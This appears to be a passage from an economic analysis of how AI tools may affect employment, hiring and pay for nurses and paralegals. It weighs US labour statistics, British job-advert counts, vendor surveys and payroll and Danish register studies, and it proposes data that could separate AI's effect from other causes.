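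Changing who may do the work is politically harder because it affects pay. Many nurses and paralegals earn more than aides or clerks partly because they hold a licence or because a rule requires a trained person to do the work, though Acemoglu and colleagues describe incumbents mainly as an obstacle. A nurse who wants to take on some of doctors' tasks but opposes giving nurses' tasks to aides with AI may be protecting patients, her pay or both.

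States could limit these risks by licensing tasks instead of whole occupations. A state might let registered nurses treat uncomplicated urinary infections with an approved tool, provided that a doctor is on call and the clinic reports complications, much as Alaska requires reports on its justice workers. This would extend nurses' reach where mistakes are easiest to contain. But the nurse or the software must first diagnose the case as uncomplicated. A nurse who does this needs enough training to recognise the exceptions, and if the software does it, patients with unusual symptoms depend on it to send them to a doctor.

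## Employment, hiring and pay so far

Law firms began adopting software that sorts documents in the late 1990s, and the United States has more paralegals now than it did then. Employment may not grow in the same way with LLMs. The latest American counts show more nurses and paralegals than a year earlier, and their pay is slightly higher. In Britain, however, one job board lists 61 per cent fewer paralegal vacancies than in August 2023. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

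### Paralegals and e-discovery

Before a trial, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, in a stage called discovery. In WGBH's *From Post-it Notes to Algorithms* (2017), Shannon Capone Kirk, who started as a lawyer in the late 1990s, describes spending weeks in warehouses and conference rooms, going through boxes of paper and marking relevant pages with Post-it notes. E-discovery software searches electronic files and picks out those likely to be relevant.

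The economist James Bessen uses the example of e-discovery software to argue that software can take over much of an occupation's work without reducing the number of jobs. He says that as searching became cheaper, law firms searched more documents and judges allowed broader requests. In an essay reposted by the trade site ComplexDiscovery, he reports that the United States had added over 50,000 jobs for paralegals and legal-support workers since 2000, and that these jobs grew faster than the labour force as a whole. Over the same period, e-discovery grew into a billion-dollar business.

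The growth continued after Bessen wrote. Census Bureau surveys republished in Data USA's *Paralegals & legal assistants* counted 379,236 paralegals and legal assistants in 2014 and 471,684 in 2024, a rise of 24 per cent. Total US employment grew by 10.9 per cent between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The occupation grew even if technology was taking over much of paralegals' work, as an Associated Press analysis had concluded in the early 2010s, according to ABA Journal's *Paralegal jobs being overtaken by technology, analysis reports*.

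It is harder to show that e-discovery caused the growth. Email and digital storage multiplied the documents in a typical lawsuit, so firms would have needed more review even if its price had not fallen. Junior lawyers like Kirk also did much of the old work. If firms gave some of it to paralegals with software, part of the paralegals' gain was work that lawyers lost. Moini (2026), who runs the legal software company Gavel, says the industry created a new occupation, the e-discovery specialist, with average pay above $80,000. Some paralegals presumably moved into it, but the growth in specialist jobs does not show what happened to the people who used to sort the documents.

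E-discovery also took over only one of a paralegal's tasks, sorting documents. Paralegals could then do more drafting and research, but LLMs can help with those too.

### The latest American figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published new projections in August 2026. The nurse practitioner figures below come from its *Fastest growing occupations*. The registered nurse figures come from WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook* and the count of paralegals comes from WageDex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, both of which republish the bureau's data. The projected change for paralegals comes from Data USA's page.

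| | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Median pay, May 2025 | Rise in median pay over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 3,465,400 | +5.6% | $97,550 | 4.2% |
| Nurse practitioners | 336,300 | +41.0% | $132,300 | 2.4% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 392,880 (employees only) | −0.3% | $62,890 | 3.1% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | +3.5% | $50,980 | 3.0% |

Paralegals' pay rose about as fast as median pay for all workers. Lawyers' pay rose faster, by 5.6 per cent to $159,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That would fit the prediction that AI favours the more expert occupation, but one year's difference could have many causes, including a change in who holds the jobs.

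The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 367,220 employed paralegals in 2024 and 7 per cent more a year later. Each count draws on about three years of employer surveys, so the real rise may have happened earlier, and a recent fall in hiring would take time to show. Still, these figures show no sign that American firms had cut paralegal jobs by May 2025.

The pandemic disrupted nurse employment more than anything yet attributable to AI. OR Manager (2024) reports that the number of working registered nurses fell by more than 100,000 in 2021, the largest drop in four decades, but was 6 per cent higher in 2022 and 2023 than in 2019. A researcher who compared nurse employment before and after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 could easily mistake this recovery for an effect of AI.

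### What the projections assume about AI

The bureau's projections for paralegals have become steadily more pessimistic over its last three editions, while those for nurses have not. The 2023–33 figures for nurses come from its *Occupations with the most job growth*, and the next edition's increase for nurse practitioners comes from *Most new jobs* (2025).

| Decade | Registered nurses | Nurse practitioners | Paralegals and legal assistants | All occupations |
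|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +6.0% | +46.3% | +1% | +4.0% |
| 2024–34 | +4.9% | +40.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |
| 2025–35 | +5.6% | +41.0% | −0.3% | +3.5% |

Earlier editions projected much faster growth in paralegal employment. Athens Technical College's *Paralegal Studies* reports bureau projections of 18 per cent for the decade to 2020 and 10 per cent for 2019 to 2029. South University's *US. Bureau of Labor Statistics on Paralegals and Assistants* gives about 4 per cent for 2022 to 2032. Moini cites 14 per cent for that decade, but the figure seems to come from an older edition.

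The lower projections are weak evidence that AI is replacing paralegals, because they are only forecasts by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They may also be too low. In its 2024–34 edition, the bureau projected 376,800 paralegal jobs in 2034, but its employer survey had already counted 392,880 in May 2025. The two figures use different methods, but the projection includes self-employed people and the survey doesn't, which should make the projection larger.

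The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) assumes in its projections that technology will progress much as it has in the past. It adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so the projections cannot show AI causing mass unemployment. AI has improved so quickly since 2023 that the assumption of ordinary progress looks doubtful for work that consists mostly of text.

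The bureau expects AI to affect some occupations. It projects a loss of 752,100 office and administrative support jobs, partly because of automation. It attributes the growth in healthcare to ageing and chronic illness. Factors other than AI are also slowing job growth overall. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) points to reports that lower immigration has contributed.

Alongside the projections, the bureau released a ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The ranking combines three estimates of what AI could do with two measures of what people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot for, then sorts occupations into four groups. TechInformed reports that the highest group contains 206 occupations.

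A high ranking does not mean that jobs will disappear. The categories do not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, and they treat each task separately, even though one task can depend on another. The estimates of what AI could do also assume the technology of mid-2023 or earlier, so they would understate what a current agent could do with a paralegal's files.

### Fewer paralegal adverts in Britain

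The most alarming figures on hiring come from GenieAI, a British company that sells AI software for legal documents. It counted adverts on the job boards Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies fell by about 21 per cent in a year on all three, and by 61 per cent on Adzuna since August 2023. The number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose by 3.1 per cent in a year, to a record 176,440 in April 2026. GenieAI attributes the contrast to generative AI.

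The one-year fall is better evidence than the 61 per cent figure because it appears on three boards, whereas a single board can lose adverts because employers have moved to a competitor. GenieAI compares the one-year fall with a drop of 7.1 per cent in all UK vacancies, so paralegal hiring does seem to have fallen faster than average. It gives no comparison for the longer period, but vacancies of all kinds in Britain fell by roughly a quarter between the summer of 2023 and the autumn of 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics.

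The timing of the fall in paralegal adverts also fits poorly with AI as the cause. If these adverts fell by 21 per cent on Adzuna in the last year, they must already have fallen by about half before that, when the tools were weaker. Faster adoption of AI would more naturally explain the fall in adverts for legal secretaries, which was only about 6 per cent up to mid-2025 and then 37 per cent in a year. Law firms could have stopped hiring paralegals early because they expected AI to improve, but GenieAI offers no evidence that they did.

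Adverts can also fall much faster than jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 paralegals, and each year 20 leave and it advertises 20 jobs to replace them. If it advertises only eight jobs one year, its adverts fall by 60 per cent but its number of paralegals falls by only 12 per cent. If only eight paralegals leave that year, perhaps because other jobs are scarce, the firm also advertises eight jobs, but its number of paralegals stays the same. GenieAI's data cannot distinguish these cases.

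The number of solicitors does not settle the matter either, because it includes everyone who holds the job, while adverts cover only new openings. Most new solicitors also started training years ago. A fair comparison would use adverts for solicitors.

Several other changes could explain part of the fall:

- **Interest rates.** The Bank of England's main rate reached 5.25 per cent in August 2023, the month from which GenieAI measures the long fall. High rates discourage house sales and company deals, which provide much paralegal work. But rates had come down by late 2025, so they explain the early fall better than the recent one.
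- **Outsourcing.** Firms can send document work to cheaper offices or specialist companies, some of them abroad. British adverts would fall even though people still did the work.
- **New routes to qualification.** Since 2021, people have been able to count paralegal work towards qualifying as a solicitor. Paralegals may stay in a job to complete the required two years, which reduces turnover, and firms may advertise some junior jobs as apprenticeships instead.
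- **The *Mazur* ruling.** Many firms gave paralegals less litigation work between this ruling in September 2025 and its reversal in March 2026.

The *Mazur* ruling came during the year in which adverts dropped by 21 per cent, so it may have contributed. If it was a major cause, adverts for litigation paralegals should recover after March 2026, while those for conveyancing and contract work should change less. The ruling would not explain the drop in adverts for legal secretaries, who do not normally run cases.

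### What legal professionals report about hiring

Relativity, an e-discovery company, published a survey in 2026 with more favourable results. *AI has boosted recruitment in legal professions worldwide* (So, 2026) reports that 24.2 per cent of respondents thought AI had increased their organisation's hiring, 9.2 per cent thought it had reduced it, and 57.9 per cent reported no effect. The market research company IDC surveyed 700 legal professionals in 20 countries and territories between April and October 2026.

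Relativity sells AI tools to law firms, so it benefits if people believe that AI creates legal jobs. GenieAI benefits if firms believe that AI can do paralegals' work. Both companies' figures could still be right, but they need support from a source with less at stake.

Even if the survey responses are accurate, they don't show that the number of paralegals is rising. The respondents included lawyers and IT staff as well as paralegals, and the published results don't break down recruitment by job. For example, a firm that recruited two AI specialists and didn't replace five paralegals who left could truthfully report that AI had increased recruitment.

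The percentages also count small and large changes equally. If 24 firms each hired one extra person because of AI and nine firms each hired five fewer, most of the affected firms would report an increase, but total hiring would fall by 21. In the same survey, 82.8 per cent of respondents said AI had helped cut costs. They may have saved on outside lawyers, software or overtime, but some of the savings could have come from leaving jobs unfilled.

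### Payroll records and Danish registers

Wider studies use employment records instead of opinions or adverts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown, and pay had changed much less than employment.

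The comparison accounts for changes that affect a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, but not for a fall in demand for one kind of work within the firm. The study also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

The authors do not report a separate result for paralegals. Paralegal work is heavily exposed by most measures, so young paralegals could well be among those affected, but an average over many occupations cannot show that. The authors give nursing aides as one example of a less exposed occupation in which employment kept growing. Aides need much less training than registered nurses and do less paperwork, so this is only indirect evidence about nurses.

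A study by the AI company Anthropic is consistent with the payroll data. According to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*, the study found that employers were hiring young workers more slowly in highly exposed jobs, while overall unemployment had barely changed since late 2022. The most exposed occupations included programmers and customer service representatives.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no comparable effect in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official employment records. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't. In a later version, they ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch.

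Legal professionals were one of the 11 occupations in the study. International job classifications generally group paralegals separately from lawyers, so the legal result probably describes lawyers. The study did not cover nurses.

The Danish and American results may both be right, because workers who already have jobs can keep their pay and hours while their employers hire fewer beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at whole workplaces and found no effect, which makes a large hidden drop in hiring less likely in Denmark. But their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do many long office tasks, and Danish firms may adjust their staff differently from American ones.

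### Why nurses and paralegals may fare differently

Registered nurses spend much of their time lifting patients, walking and bending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By contrast, 80 per cent of paralegals sit continually or almost continually, according to O*NET, a US government database. Every paralegal surveyed used email daily, and most of the tasks O*NET lists for them involve documents.

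AI charting tools have saved nurses up to about 20 minutes of a 12-hour shift, or 2.8 per cent. If hospitals cut nursing staff by that full amount, it would cancel only about half of the growth projected for 2035. In experiments, legal AI tools mostly cut law students' task times by 12 to 37 per cent. If such tasks fill half of a paralegal's week and clients bring no extra work, firms would need roughly 6 to 19 per cent fewer paralegal hours.

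The calculation for paralegals leaves out lawyers' extra checking, and the one for nurses assumes that AI only helps with charting. But the savings would have to be much larger to reduce the number of nurses, because an ageing population is increasing the work and some staffing laws limit cuts.

Physical work protects jobs better than it protects pay. The bureau expects the United States to add 847,300 home health and personal care aides by 2035, more than four times the increase for registered nurses. But the median pay for aides is only $35,800 a year. Nurses could keep their jobs and still earn less if AI took over assessing patients.

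Nurses' pay also depends on how many people train. OR Manager describes a study projecting that the American nursing workforce will grow by about 1.2 million full-time equivalents, to 4.56 million by 2035. The bureau projects only 3.66 million jobs, but its figure uses different definitions and covers employment rather than the supply of nurses. Still, if supply grew much faster than hospitals' demand, nurses' pay could stagnate regardless of AI.

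Patients seldom pay the full price of their care, so cheaper charting won't create nursing jobs by leading patients to have more operations. Public insurance also sustains demand for care when patients have less money, as long as governments continue to pay.

Law firms are more exposed to their clients' finances. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies spent less on outside lawyers and relied more on their own, and law firms cut staff, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Falling demand, rather than automation, caused those cuts.

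If AI makes legal work cheaper but clients spend as much on it as before, paralegals could keep their jobs. A company that always spends $1 million can buy 25 per cent more legal work when the price falls by 20 per cent. This protects paralegals only if the extra work includes their tasks and software fees don't use up the savings. They are at greater risk when the client has a fixed amount of work, such as 50 contracts to review, because a lower price doesn't create more contracts.

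### Data that could separate the explanations

A fall in paralegal jobs would look much the same in employment statistics whether AI, weak demand or outsourcing caused it. Records of hours and completed cases would show the difference:

| Cause | Paralegal hours per case | Cases completed | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work and demand stays flat | Fall | No change | Larger falls at firms that use more AI |
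| Clients have less legal work | No change | Fall | Fewer adverts for lawyers too |
| Firms outsource the work | No change if outside staff are included | No change | More jobs at contractors |
| Firms change job titles | No change if trainees are included | No change | More apprentices and trainees |

If AI lowered prices enough to create demand, hours per case would fall while the number of cases rose. Many law firms record hours by case for billing, so researchers could compare offices of the same firm that received a tool in different months, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did with customer-support teams. They could also check whether the work had moved to lawyers.

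Hospitals could do the same with nursing hours per patient day. They would have to adjust for how sick the patients were, because a hospital with more intensive care patients needs more nurses whatever software it uses. They would also have to record overtime and unfilled posts. If a hospital is short of 50 nurses and AI reduces the number it needs by 20, nobody loses a job, but the hospital advertises 20 fewer vacancies.

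Garfield, an AI-based English law firm whose debt-recovery services start at £2, could provide a direct test of demand for legal work. If small claims increase as such services spread, some creditors are pursuing debts they would previously have written off. If the total stays flat while other firms handle fewer claims, the software is mostly doing work those firms would otherwise have done. Court statistics could show whether the total rises, but researchers would also need the firms' own case numbers to see whether work is moving between them.
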